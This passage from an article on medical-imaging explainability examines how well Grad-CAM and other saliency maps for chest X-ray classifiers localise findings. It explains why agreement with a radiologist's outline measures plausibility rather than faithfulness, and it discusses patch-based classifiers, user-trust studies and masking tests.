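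The maps did worse on findings that were small, elongated or irregular. Saporta and colleagues suspect that the cause is Grad-CAM's coarse grid, which also limited its maps of small brain tumours. The X-rays were usually about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell of the 14 by 14 grid covers roughly 140 by 140 pixels. When an X-ray showed several instances of a finding, the map often merged them into one large area.

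Localisation was somewhat better when the network was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285 across all findings. Saporta and colleagues suggest that maps could be safer to use with confident positive predictions, but the correlation is too weak to show that a single patient's map is reliable. The network detected support devices, such as tubes, very well, yet Grad-CAM's highest point fell on the device in only 36 per cent of cases.

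The benchmark compares outlines, so it doesn't measure whether a map helps radiologists make better diagnoses, which is the purpose of showing one. Outside medicine, Chu, Roy and Andreas tested in 2020 whether integrated gradients maps helped people estimate age from photographs of faces. Nguyen and colleagues report that the maps led to no significant improvement. An equivalent study for X-rays would compare radiologists' diagnoses with no AI, with the prediction alone, and with the prediction and a map. It would need enough wrong predictions to show whether the map makes radiologists more likely to accept them, as explanations did with the adversarial pictures of dogs.

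### Why a radiologist's agreement measures plausibility

A radiologist's outline shows where an expert can see a disease. It contains no information about the network, so a saliency map's agreement with it measures plausibility, as other localisation scores do. If a network relied on a hospital's tag in the image, faithful maps would rank lower on this measure, which would hide a fault the hospital needs to know about.

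A low score is just as hard to interpret, because the network, the map or both may be wrong. Saporta and colleagues call the case where only the map is wrong the "nightmare scenario", because a hospital might then reject a reliable network.

One way to reduce the ambiguity is to build the explanation into the network. *MedicalPatchNet* (2026) presents such a classifier, which works on separate patches of the X-ray. On the ten findings in the benchmark, it detected disease about as well as an ordinary network, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.907 compared with 0.908, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the map consists of the patch scores that produce the prediction, a peak in the wrong place is evidence about the network itself, though it doesn't show what the network found in that patch.

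Users' preferences are no better than outlines as a guide to whether a map is faithful. The students in the ShapBPT study liked crisp maps, and guided backpropagation produces crisp maps even from a network with random weights. Kares and colleagues found no significant difference in trust or satisfaction among guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and LIME. Average satisfaction was close to 4 out of 5 in every group, although participants were wrong about more than a third of the single images.

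Even a specialist who knows where the disease is can't tell from a well-placed highlight whether the network used that area. The breast MRI network described earlier missed nearly half of the malignant samples, so there is little reason to assume that it always relied on the lesion. The radiologist's outline is more useful for choosing what to mask. If covering the outlined lesion with a suitable fill barely changes the score, while covering an equally large area elsewhere lowers it sharply, the network depends more on the second area, even if the heatmap highlights the lesion.
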